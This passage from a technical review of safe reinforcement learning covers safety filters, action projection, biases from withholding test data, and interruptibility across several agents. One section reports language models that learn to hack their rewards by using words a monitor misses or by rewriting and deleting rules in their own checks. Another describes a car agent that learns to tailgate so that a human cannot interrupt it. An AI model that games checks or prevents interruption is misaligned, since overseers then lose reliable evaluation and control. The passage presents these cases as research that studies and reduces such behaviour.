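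Together the lemmas imply that the best return in E′ equals the best safe return in E. An optimal policy in E′ therefore performs as well in E as the best safe policy, as long as the wrapper stays on. The learning algorithm needs no changes, so its existing convergence guarantees still apply.

Hunt and colleagues chose random replacements because, if the filter always substituted the same safe action, proposing an unsafe action would have the same result as proposing that safe one, and the agent would not learn to prefer the safe one. They expect random replacement to discourage unsafe proposals because it makes the results more variable. A more direct reason is that the average safe action is usually worse than the best one. If there are two safe actions, worth 1 and 0.2, an unsafe proposal is worth 0.6 on average, so an agent that maximises reward will learn to propose the better safe action.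 The drawback is that the robot sometimes executes a poor action when the filter could have chosen a good one.

In their experiments, the agent worked from images, an object detector located the hazards, and a formally verified monitor checked each action. Ordinary PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions while learning each of four simulated tasks, and PPO in the wrapped environment took none. Final rewards were similar on three tasks. On the fourth, keeping a set distance behind another car, PPO scored 967 in the wrapped environment and 529 without the wrapper. These figures are medians over at least four runs.

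One of the tasks rewarded unsafe behaviour, because hitting an obstacle produced more objects for the agent to collect. The wrapper prevented the agent from exploiting this. The wrapper's guarantee depends on accurate models of how the hazards move and a known bound on the detector's error, so somebody has to know the constraint before training begins.

### Why the filter must permit every safe action

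*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) extends the argument to continuous states and actions, and to filters that choose replacements deterministically. It defines safety strictly: the agent must avoid failure with probability 1. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the agent can remain for ever without failing. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω*. A perfect filter φ then satisfies two conditions in every state of Ω*:

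- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal a
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

When the agent proposes action a in state s, the filtered environment returns the reward and next state that φ(s, a) would produce. The theorem has three parts. First, the agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. Second, an algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered one if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. Third, a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter stays on.

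The proof of the last part compares the best value available from a state in the two problems. For any value function V,

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe ã of [r(s, ã) + γ E V(s′)].

The two sides are equal because the filter turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The optimal values in both problems therefore satisfy the same equation, and since that equation has only one solution, they are equal.

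The equality fails if the filter is too cautious. In the earlier example, the short route was worth 10 without tests and the long one was worth 8. If the filter blocks the slope even where the wheels would grip, the best policy in the filtered environment takes the long route. A learner that converges to this policy earns 2 points less per delivery than it would on the short route.

This condition is the main limitation for an agent that doesn't yet know its constraint. The agent can't start with a perfect filter, and a safe filter based on little data must block many safe actions. Deliberate tests can make the filter more permissive, but the theorem also assumes a fixed filter, and the filter changes while the agent is still learning from tests. The theorem therefore supports training the task policy through a finished filter, but it doesn't cover what the policy should learn from the tests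 that produced the filter.

The accompanying experiments used a simulated two-wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety-Gym. In the Goal task, the robot drove to a target without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. The task learner was SAC, with one of two filters:

- The value-based filter used a learned estimate of safety to decide whether to allow the proposed action.
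- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy. It allowed the proposal only if the robot could come to a stop safely.

The comparison methods were unfiltered SAC, with episodes ending after a violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost. Each method had five runs. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its safety estimate was imperfect. It still had fewer violations than either unfiltered method.

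Both filtered versions matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones. In the Circle task, the rollout-based version learned much faster and reached a significantly higher return, probably because driving fast near a wall often leads to collisions that end the episode. The filter made less difference to learning speed in the Goal task, where the robot could often reach the target by a safe, direct path.

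These results are good evidence that a permissive filter need not reduce performance. They are less informative about the total number of training steps and violations, because training the safety policy behind the filters took 2 million steps. The task learners trained for 100,000 steps in the Goal comparison and 150,000 in the Circle comparison, and the violation counts cover only those steps. The experiments also didn't compare different learning tuples or test a policy trained without the filter and then deployed with it.

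### When many proposals lead to the same action

Even with a perfect filter, the learner may have trouble finding the optimal policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study what they call action aliasing, where a filter projects many unsafe proposals onto one safe action, and compare two ways to include the filter in training.

A designer can treat the safety projection as part of the environment or as the final layer of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the critic estimates the value of the proposed action, and the projection is one step in how the environment responds. If it is the policy's final layer, the critic estimates the value of the executed action, and the learner differentiates through the projection to compute how to change the proposed action.

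Both approaches have the same optimal values. They also make identical updates throughout training when the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates only state values, because in both the policy gradient uses the probability of the proposed action and the critic doesn't take an action as input. They differ for deterministic policies, whose updates depend on how the value changes with the action.

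Suppose the highest safe speed near the edge is 1 metre per second, and driving at speed ã is worth

q(ã) = 10 − 5(ã − 0.6)².

The best speed is 0.6, but the policy currently proposes 2. The filter reduces this to 1, which has a value of 9.2. Proposals of 1.5 or 3 would also have a value of 9.2, so an accurate critic in the safeguarded environment has a slope of 0 at 2, which gives the learner no indication that it should slow down.

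Safeguarding the policy doesn't solve this. The critic now has a slope of −4 at the executed speed of 1, which correctly favours driving more slowly. But the learner multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed speed changes with the proposed speed, and that rate is 0 because a slightly lower proposal still leads to a speed of 1. If the policy also controls steering, it can still learn that, since the filter changes only the speed. In general, projection removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, and it removes more at a corner where several limits meet.

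In practice, aliasing harms learning less in the safeguarded environment. A neural-network critic is rarely exactly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to improve. When the projection is part of the policy instead, its derivative is exactly zero in the blocked direction, however inaccurate the critic is.

### Restoring the missing gradient

The usual remedy in a safeguarded environment is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, w(a − ã)². With w = 1, proposing 2 metres per second reduces the reward by 1 point. The penalty also changes the slope at 2 from 0 to −2, which pushes the policy towards proposing a lower speed. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns to assign lower values to actions that lead to corrections later on.

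A penalty in the reward can't restore the gradient that the projection removes from a safeguarded policy. Designers can instead add the squared correction to the policy's loss. The added term accounts only for the current correction, and its effect weakens as the proposed speed approaches the limit of 1. With small updates, each step covers only a fraction of the remaining distance, so the proposed speed never reaches the better speeds below the limit.

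Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties for each proposed action. This critic can detect that a speed of 0.9, which needs no correction now, may lead to one a moment later. It can therefore move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with seven training runs per method: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around an obstacle and managing a building's energy use. Without remedies, safeguarding the environment and safeguarding the policy gave identical results for A2C, a policy-gradient method with a stochastic policy. For TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, safeguarding the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where safeguarding the policy was slightly better. Several of the safeguarded-policy runs failed to converge.

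Both remedies improved the safeguarded policy on all four tasks. The penalty critic worked better on three, where staying safe and performing well largely required the same actions, and the direct loss did better in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. On every task, at least one of the two matched or beat the safeguarded environment with a penalty.

That last comparison gives safeguarding the policy an advantage, because it uses the better of two remedies for that approach, while the safeguarded environment had only one. The main results also show each method with the best of four penalty weights. The choice of weight can matter, since large penalties made performance on the pendulum much worse in the safeguarded environment. With A2C, penalties improved performance substantially on the pendulum and quadrotor but reduced it slightly in navigation.

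Safeguarding the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computation. Treating the filter as part of the environment is therefore the better starting point for most designers, with a small penalty if the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter has to correct.

### Dependence on the filter

A task policy trained this way may be unsafe on its own. In the speed example, a policy that proposes 3 metres per second earns the same reward as one that proposes 1 while the filter is on. If the filter fails, the first policy may drive the robot off the dock, and the designer could not have predicted this from the training return.

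Supporters of the approach accept this because they evaluate and deploy the policy and filter together. *Safety Filtering While Training* argues that the agent should train on the same system that designers will later evaluate, so it can learn to account for the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive "touchdown" game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its task policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because those overrides make them easier for an opponent to exploit. Zhang and colleagues also deploy the filter with the task policy and leave safety out of the task reward.

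Treating the safety filter as part of the environment is reasonable if the filter is reliable and permanent. A policy can learn to avoid overrides that reduce its reward, but it has no incentive to avoid those that don't. A designer who wants some protection against a filter failure should therefore penalize overrides, and check in simulation how the policy behaves with the filter off, as Daneshmand and colleagues did with their recovery policy.

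Depending on the filter is a bigger problem when the filter changes, as it must while the agent is still learning its constraint. Suppose the policy has settled on proposing 3 metres per second, and the filter reduces this to 1. Further tests show that 2 is safe, so the designer raises the limit. The robot immediately starts driving at 2 metres per second, a speed it has never used for a delivery. By the formula above, the value of its behaviour falls from 9.2 to 0.2, even though the filter is more accurate and the robot is still safe.

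Old data also become misleading, because a replay buffer of proposed actions would still show that proposing 3 metres per second leads to driving at 1. Records of executed actions remain correct, because driving at 1 metre per second has the same result under either filter. An on-policy learner such as the one in *FAITH* largely avoids this problem by training the task policy only on fresh data. An off-policy learner should store both the proposed and executed actions, so that the designer can discard the outdated proposals and keep the record of what the robot did.

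## When leaving data out removes bias and when it adds bias

In the route example, dropping every delivery that contained a test restored the short route's correct value of 10, because the testing rule took over at random and the interrupted deliveries would otherwise have gone as well as the others. If tests happen mainly on deliveries that are already going badly, dropping those deliveries makes the route look better than it is.

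### How deleting episodes can reverse a choice

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, shows this with a small decision problem. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* can be rebuilt with simpler numbers on the dock. Suppose action a is a shortcut that yields 10 half the time. The other half of the time it leads to a wet patch, where the delivery fails and yields 0. Action b always yields 7. The true value of a is

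0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

so the robot should choose b. Now suppose the robot tests its grip whenever it reaches the wet patch, and the designer deletes every episode that contains a test. The only remaining episodes with action a are those that yielded 10. The learner therefore values a at 10 and chooses it, which costs the robot 2 points per delivery on average.

The robot also ends up on the wet patch more often, so it runs more tests. A task policy that accounts for the reward lost to tests may learn to avoid them, but deleting the episodes has the opposite effect here. In the post's example, b is worth γ/2 and a is worth γ/3, and deletion raises the estimate for a to 2γ/3.

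The bias doesn't require a test on every visit. If the robot tests on a fraction q of its visits to the wet patch, the learner's estimate for a is

(0.5 × 10) / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q)) = 10 / (2 − q).

This exceeds 7 once q passes 4/7, or about 57%. When q is 90%, the estimate is 9.1. More data won't correct the estimate, even though the robot keeps some episodes from every state.

Social scientists face a similar problem when they use records of stops or arrests to estimate discrimination in later police actions, such as the use of force. Discrimination may also have influenced whom the police stopped, and therefore which cases are in the records. Estimates from those records can severely understate discrimination (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*).

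### Dropping only the test

The designer could instead withhold only the test step. The learner then still has the record of choosing a and arriving at the wet patch, so it knows that this happens half the time. With Q-learning and no discounting, it computes

Q(a) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V(wet patch),

where V(wet patch) is its estimate of what the robot can earn from there without a test. If the robot tests on 90% of visits, the learner can use the other 10% to find that this value is 0. It then correctly values a at 5.

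If the robot tests on every visit, the learner never updates V(wet patch), so its estimate for a depends on the starting value. With a starting value of 10, the learner values a at 10, the same error as before. A starting value of 0 gives the right answer only because the wet patch happens to be worth 0 without a test. If it were worth 8, a would be worth 9, but the learner would still value a at 5. A neural network would estimate V(wet patch) from similar states, perhaps the dry floor nearby, where deliveries usually succeed.

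In Q-learning, if testing is one of the available actions and the learner never updates the value of testing, a high starting value could make it look like the best choice. The designer therefore has to exclude testing from the maximum over actions in the update target.

Leaving tests out is therefore sound only under certain conditions:

- The decision to withhold a record doesn't depend on an outcome the learner needs to estimate.
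- The remaining records cover every state and action the task policy must evaluate.
- The learner carries value correctly across the gap left by a missing step.
- The learner knows which steps were tests.

### Choosing what to withhold before seeing the outcome

For a given state and action, the frequency of an outcome in the retained data is

P(outcome | kept) = P(outcome) × P(kept | outcome) / P(kept).

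The retained data give the right frequencies only if the chance of keeping a record doesn't depend on what happened next, so that P(kept | outcome) = P(kept). In the deleted-episode example, the designer keeps every episode in which action a yields 10 and deletes the other half of the episodes with action a. Given action a, P(kept | 10) is 1 and P(kept) is 0.5, so the apparent probability of earning 10 is multiplied by 1/0.5 = 2 and rises from 50% to 100%.

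*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that single steps meet this condition under Orseau and Armstrong's model of interruptions. The state determines the chance of an interruption before the environment responds, so the outcome provides no further information about whether one occurred. But the proof doesn't hold for arbitrary labels. For example, if a designer removed every transition into a particular state, the agent would learn that it could never reach that state.

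The same testing rule can be harmless when the designer drops single steps but harmful when the designer drops whole episodes. The robot tests because it is on the wet patch, which is the starting point for the test step but an outcome of the earlier choice between a and b. Dropping every episode that contains a test therefore selects the data about that choice by its outcome. A designer who wants to withhold whole episodes should select them before they begin, for example at random.

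Labelling a trip as a safety test after its outcome is known can easily break the condition. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 20% of its trips down the slope, and its software labels a trip as a safety test only when it detects slipping. If the designer withholds the labelled trips, the task learner trains only on trips without a slip.

Hidden information can cause a similar error. In the earlier example of a dock that was damp half the time, a supervisor ordered 90% of the tests when the floor was damp. If half of all visits are tests, the floor is damp on only 10% of the remaining visits. With the same slip rates on damp and dry floor as in the tests, the overall rate in the task learner's data is

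0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%,

compared with 55% in the constraint model's data and a true rate of 35%. Separating the data has given the two learners opposite errors. Recording what the supervisor saw would correct both.

### Filtering by content in language models

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. An automatic monitor flagged some hacks but always missed certain others. The experiment withheld records chosen by their content, but these were not safety tests, so it is evidence about selection effects and bears on safety-learning actions only by analogy.

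Ward and colleagues compared three ways to use the flags. Filtering leaves flagged answers out of the updates, and a penalty lowers their reward. Their own method, gradient routing, lets flagged answers update only a removable part of the model:

1. It adds two small sets of parameters, called adapters, to a model whose original parameters stay fixed.
2. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the second, with twice the usual gradient.
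3. After training, the designer removes the second adapter.

The model also practises during training with the second adapter switched off, so that it can work without it.

The direct reinforcement-learning comparison with filtering used a small language model (135 million parameters) on six toy tasks. In one task, the model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned 1 point for a correct answer. On some questions, it could earn an extra 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed".

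Suppose the model gives equal numbers of plain correct answers, answers with "actually" and answers with "indeed". Filtering removes the answers with "actually". The remaining plain answers earn 1 and those with "indeed" earn 1.1, so a learner that compares answers with the average of 1.05 will reinforce "indeed". The reward already favoured the extra words before filtering, but now the model can learn to earn the extra reward only through the word that the filter doesn't detect.

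Across the six tasks, filtering and penalties both nearly eliminated the hacks the monitor could detect, but the models still used the undetected ones at high rates. Gradient routing reduced hacking more than any other method tested, but it often did worse than a penalty on the intended task. Its success also depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an arithmetic task, the routed model hacked about 60% of the time. They chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties would fail on other tasks.

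A larger experiment compared routing with a penalty, but not with filtering. A model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both a solution and the code to check it. The monitor detected only one kind of hack, rewriting the check to pass automatically. With a penalty, the model stopped doing this, but on about 26% of attempts it removed a rule from the check instead. The routed model hacked on 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before this training. The routing itself mattered, because when both adapters learned from every answer, removing the second adapter still left a hack rate of about 22%.

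Ward and colleagues compared routing with filtering in a third experiment, where a 32-billion-parameter model learned to copy recorded solutions to coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and a random 20% of those were labelled. Removing the labelled recordings only reduced the share of hacks in the remaining data from 50% to about 44%. Only filtering and ordinary training without safeguards produced models that hacked on more than roughly 5% of the test tasks. Since the labels were random, filtering probably failed because it removed too few hacks, not because it systematically missed certain kinds.

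When explicitly prompted to hack, the routed model produced no hacks, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30% of tasks. These results come from only one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

These results are evidence against identifying safety tests by searching the logs for suspicious behaviour. They are much weaker evidence against leaving out steps chosen by a separate testing rule, because the designer can label those steps accurately before the outcome is known.

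### Removing the tests from the baseline too

Ward and colleagues also found a more specific problem, which affects any learner that compares returns within a group. Their algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for other answers to the same prompt. Flagged answers tended to earn more, so including them in the average made the unflagged answers look worse. Ward and colleagues therefore calculated the average from only the unflagged answers.

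Safety tests would often cause the opposite error, because they tend to earn less. Suppose four deliveries earn 6, 8, 0 and 0, and the last two contain tests. The average of all four is 3.5, so the learner would reinforce both ordinary deliveries, at +2.5 and +4.5. The average of the two ordinary deliveries is 7, so using that instead would give them −1 and +1, which correctly favours the better one.

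The effect of using the wrong average depends on how the designer chose the tests. If a separate rule assigned them at random, the wrong average adds noise but leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. If the choice depended on what the task policy did, the retained actions are no longer a representative sample of the policy's actions, and the wrong average also changes the expected gradient.

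### Keeping enough of the right data

Even if the designer chooses the tests independently of their outcomes, the remaining data may be too sparse. The usual coverage requirement is only that any action the task policy might take has some chance of appearing in the data, so a dataset can meet it and still contain too few examples of some actions to be useful.

Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, studies an agent that estimates returns from whole episodes, using importance weights to correct for overrides. In one example, the final action yields −1 or −3, and the task policy would choose each half the time, so the correct value is −2. In episode n, an override forces the −3 action with probability

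1 − 1/(n log n).

Both outcomes occur infinitely often, but the estimate never converges to −2. If the first −1 came in episode 1,000, it would have a weight of about 6,900, while the earlier episodes would have a combined weight of about 500. The weighted average would jump to about −1.1.

In this example, dropping the overridden episodes would remove the need for large weights, since every remaining episode would count equally. Their average would be unbiased and would approach −2, because the overrides don't depend on the outcome. But on average only three or four of the first million episodes would remain, so withholding would be almost useless in practice.

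Raising the override probability more slowly avoids the failure. Armstrong proves that the weighted estimates converge if the override probability in episode n is 1 − 1/log n, provided that the task policy has some chance of trying every action in every state. That schedule allows overrides about 86% of the time in episode 1,000 and 93% in episode one million. Capping the probability at any fixed value below 100% also works.

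The pattern of overrides within an episode also matters. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent can earn 1 point at each of two places, but an override always occurs at exactly one of them. Each place is free of overrides half the time, but no episode earns 2 points. If the robot always tested its grip on one of two slopes, a designer who deleted every episode with a test would have no deliveries left.

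Q-learning could still learn from this robot's untested steps because it estimates the value of each slope separately and then adds the rewards. Dropping single steps therefore requires coverage of each state and action, while dropping whole episodes requires that of complete trajectories.

### Carrying value across the gap

When the designer drops a test from the middle of a trajectory, the step before it still needs a correct target. Suppose an untested delivery is worth 10 from the top of the slope and 12 from the bottom, because the robot loses 2 points by driving down. After a test at the top, a supervisor carries the robot to the bottom. If the software deletes the test and joins the steps on either side, the robot appears to have reached the bottom without losing the 2 points, so the value of reaching the top looks like 12 instead of 10.

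The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the robot backs off after the test to a place worth 8, joining the steps gives a value of 8, while treating the start of the test as the end of the episode gives 0. PPO usually combines rewards over several steps before it uses a value estimate, so one bad join can affect many earlier updates.

To estimate the return without tests, the learner should stop the sequence where the test begins and use its own value estimate for that state:

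r + γ V(top of slope).

It can then start a new sequence after the test. The estimate has to come from untested visits, so this works only if enough of them remain.

A designer who wants the return with tests included should instead keep the test's effects in the return, as in the *SafeExplorer* theorem, but leave out the update to the test action itself. Those effects include the time the test takes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a four-second test reduces the present value of a later reward of 10 to about 6.6.

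### Tests by other agents

Leaving a robot's own tests out of its policy updates doesn't remove the effect of another robot's tests. Suppose a second robot blocks the ramp whenever it tests its grip there. The first robot's deliveries slow down, but its log doesn't record the cause. It therefore learns from the second robot's tests even if its record of its own is accurate.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is too close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following dangerously closely, although Bob never interrupts his own car.

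Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility is hard to apply to several learners, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The paper therefore uses a different definition, dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that agents keep trying every combination of state and action, and that the interruption rate not affect the probability of any possible update, given the current values, state and action.

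Q-learning meets this definition if every agent records the actions of all the agents and explores enough. Each agent can then attribute a change in reward to the actions that caused it. But the number of combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of agents, so designers often use independent learners, which record only their own actions and can fail even with Q-learning.

The paper's counterexample has two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if they match. Interruptions force the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second already prefers 1 and explores at random with probability ε. If θ is its probability of interruption, it chooses 0 with probability

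(ε/2) × (1 − θ).

With ε = 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ = 0.9. The first agent's average reward for choosing 0 therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Its reward depends on an interruption it can't observe, even though its learning rule ignores interruptions.

The paper proposes signalling every agent whenever any agent has been interrupted, so that all of them leave that step out of their updates. It proves that this makes independent learners dynamically safely interruptible, under the same exploration conditions and with a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that doesn't itself depend on the interruption rate. The proof relies on the earlier condition that interruptions don't depend on outcomes once the state and the agents' actions are known.

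Discarding every step that contains a test can remove much of the data. If each of ten agents has an independent 10% chance of a test at each step, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of steps contain no test. With 50 agents, the figure is about 0.5%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover which stable pattern of behaviour the agents settle on. Several may be possible, and interruptions can still influence the outcome by changing how often the agents visit each state. The proofs cover tables of values, not neural networks, which may overfit the states that interruptions lead to. The paper suggests giving more weight to steps from agents that have gone a long time without an interruption, but doesn't test this.

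### When the task policy learns to explore

Test actions are easy to label when a separate rule chooses them, because the software can record when it used that rule. Modern policy-gradient methods often have no such rule. Designers commonly reward the policy for varying its actions or reaching unfamiliar states, so one policy learns both to explore and to earn the task's reward. Driving slowly down the slope may then be both a test and part of a delivery.

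To withhold exploratory steps from updates, it is better to give the exploration bonus to a second policy and record which policy acted than to withhold every step whose bonus is larger than its task reward. Some bonuses measure how surprising the next state was, so the decision to withhold would depend on the outcome. Labelling steps by the chosen action alone would still be a problem, because masking a policy's own actions can change what it learns to maximise.

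The task policy may still learn to run some tests without any bonus, if the information helps it earn more reward in the same episode. In the shortcut example, suppose the robot can pay 1 point to check whether the patch is wet before it chooses. If the patch is dry, it takes the shortcut and earns 10. If it is wet, it chooses b and earns 7. The average return is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 7.5,

which is better than always choosing b. This check teaches the robot about a hazard, but it is also part of the best way to do the task. If the designer withholds it from the policy updates, the task policy has no way to learn that checking is worth the cost.

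Such a policy won't necessarily collect the data needed for the constraint model, though. It has no incentive to test a slope if the result couldn't improve its deliveries, even if the designer needs to know where the limit lies. Those tests still require a separate rule or bonus, and the designer has the strongest case for leaving them out of policy updates.

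## What leaving data out costs in learning speed

When a designer leaves a test out of the policy updates, the robot has still spent time on the slope, and it has to take another step somewhere to replace the missing update. On a physical robot, these extra environment steps are often the biggest drawback. Leaving tests out also takes more computation, which matters more in simulation, where steps are easy to run. It can also lead to more safety violations during training, since a robot that needs more steps has more chances to fall off the dock. A method can reduce one of these problems and make another much worse.

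### The steps that remain

In the two-action example, the task policy chose each action half the time, and the testing rule forced the second action on 30% of steps. Withholding those forced steps leaves 7,000 out of 10,000 steps for the policy update.

Importance weighting uses all 10,000, but the uneven weights make the estimate noisier. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of on-policy steps that would give an equally precise estimate. As a share of the data it is

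(average of w)² / (average of w²).

The weight w is 1.43 on 35% of steps and 0.77 on the other 65%. The weights average 1, and their squares average

0.35 × 1.43² + 0.65 × 0.77² ≈ 1.10,

so the effective share is 1/1.10, or about 91%. Withholding therefore needs 0.91/0.70 = 1.3 times as many environment steps as weighting. If violations happen at a constant rate, there will also be 1.3 times as many of them.

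The 91% figure is a rule of thumb that is accurate when most of the noise comes from rewards that vary for reasons unrelated to the action, such as traffic on the dock. The rewards in the example never vary. With a baseline of 0.9, every retained step gives a gradient of exactly +0.05, so withholding has no sampling noise, while weighting still has some.

For a general test rate e in this example, withholding keeps 1 − e of the data and weighting keeps 1 − e². With tests on 5% of steps, withholding keeps 95% and weighting keeps 99.75%, a difference that training noise would probably hide. Weighting can't recover everything because the learner needs to compare the two actions, and the forced steps add data only about the second. At the example's original test rate, the first action appears on 35% of steps under either method.

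The gain from weighting almost disappears if the task policy would rarely choose the test action. Suppose the policy would creep down the slope 1% of the time, and the testing rule still takes over on 30% of steps. Each creeping step then gets a weight of about 0.03, and the effective share is 70.7%, compared with 70% for withholding. A policy-gradient learner therefore loses very little by leaving out tests like these.

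A dynamics model can gain much more from the data, because what it learns about grip during a test also applies to ordinary driving. The *ActSafe* agent, for example, planned its tasks with a model learned from exploratory data. How much withholding the data slows learning therefore depends heavily on how the task learner could have used it.

The calculation also treats every record as equally helpful, which isn't always true. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, removing harmful records raised returns, although the experiment had only three runs and tested each training round separately. In the original example, where the alternative to withholding the tests is to include them without correction, the learner that uses more data never finds the better action.

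### Why whole episodes cost more

If ten such steps in a row are independent, their effective shares multiply, so weighting whole episodes keeps 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 39% of the data. The chance that an episode contains no test is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%. The table gives the same figures for other test rates.

| Share of steps that are tests | Withhold single steps | Weight single steps | Weight ten-step episodes | Keep only untouched ten-step episodes |
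|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.75% | 98% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 91% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 6% | 0.1% |

Withholding single steps avoids this collapse if the learner bootstraps, meaning that its update target includes its own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the robot runs a test on the sixth step of a delivery. A learner that needs a full recorded return without tests can't use the first five steps, because the test affected the rest of the delivery. A bootstrapping learner can still update the third step, because it needs only that step's recorded transition and an estimate of the next state's value. Out of 1,000 ten-step deliveries, it can use about 7,000 transitions, while a learner restricted to untouched deliveries can use about 28 deliveries, or 280 transitions.

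This makes the accuracy of the value estimates matter more. To exclude the tests, PPO has to stop adding up recorded rewards at the next test. When 30% of steps are tests, a run of ordinary steps has an average length of only 3.3, so PPO relies on its value estimates much sooner than usual. Early in training those estimates are poor, and the 70% figure doesn't account for their effect.

A designer can also avoid the collapse by grouping the tests. If the robot confines the same number of test steps to 30% of its deliveries, chosen in advance, the other 70% remain intact. Dropping whole episodes then discards no more data than dropping single steps. *FAITH* uses a similar arrangement, in which the backup policy controls separate trajectories.

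### Where the missing steps fall

A learner that keeps 70% of its data overall can lose much more than 30% in the states that matter most. Suppose a third of the robot's steps are at the top of the slope, the state on which the choice between the short and long routes depends. If the testing rule takes over on 90% of those steps and never acts elsewhere, tests make up 30% of all steps. But the task policy keeps only a tenth of its data from the top of the slope, so it needs ten times as many visits to learn what to do there.

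*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives this effect for a fixed intervention policy that acts in state s with probability g(s). If g is always 0 or 1, the policy gradient is zero wherever the intervention policy acts, so the task policy can stay unreliable in states with frequent interventions.

For values of g between 0 and 1, differentiating the mixture of the two policies gives each step a weight of

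(1 − g) · π(a|s) / b(a|s),

where b is the mixture. This is the probability that the task policy chose the action. In the two-action example it is 1 for the first action and 0.54 for the second, which are the importance weights multiplied by 0.7. The average gradient is +0.035 per recorded step, the same as withholding gives. A designer who knows how often tests happen, but has no record of which steps were tests, could use these weights.

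A common remedy for the missing signal is an extra loss that trains the task policy to imitate the interventions. Daneshmand and colleagues used one to teach successful recoveries, but imitating tests would teach the robot to creep towards the edge. A better remedy is to limit how often the robot tests in any one state. If it tested on half of its visits to the top of the slope instead of 90%, the task policy would need twice as many visits as it would without tests, instead of ten times as many.

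### Keeping every overridden step

Most experiments on learning speed test safety filters, and they keep the overridden steps. Krasowski and colleagues compared their four learning tuples on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They ran five algorithms ten times each: TD3, SAC, DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning), PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions.

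On the quadrotor, averaged over the algorithms, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. This held whether the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones or projected them onto the closest safe one. Recording the executed action helped under projection but hurt under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen.

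The averages hide a difference between algorithms. On the pendulum with projection, continuous PPO, an on-policy method, finished with a mean reward of −1.14 (the best possible is 0) when it trained on executed actions and −0.06 when it trained on proposed ones. The filter was still correcting 76% of its steps in the first case and practically none in the second. TD3, an off-policy method, finished at −0.07 with either kind of action. Projection therefore doesn't make executed actions safe to use with an on-policy learner.

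Recording both versions of an override gives the learner an extra record without an extra environment step, but under replacement it still lowered performance. More records from the same experience don't necessarily speed up learning, especially if an on-policy learner can't use them correctly.

Overall, filtered learners converged about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, and they received more reward early in training. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to choose from. However, Krasowski and colleagues point out that an unfiltered agent may sometimes learn more about its environment by trying unsafe actions.

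Every tuple in the benchmark keeps the overridden transition in some form, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much dropping the transition would slow learning. Its results do show that the choice of tuple alone can make a large difference, so comparing dropping the transition with a badly chosen tuple would make dropping it look better than it is.

### Filtering, penalties and safe resets

The theorem on perfect filters describes where a learner ends up but doesn't say how quickly it gets there. For *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured the speed on a simulated quadrotor. It had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds while staying inside limits slightly tighter than the path itself. They trained PPO five times for each version and kept the filter on during evaluation. They tried three changes to training, separately and together:

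- Filtering: the safety filter corrects the policy's actions during training as well as afterwards.
- Penalties: the reward falls by the squared size of each correction, multiplied by a weight.
- Safe resets: each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe path.

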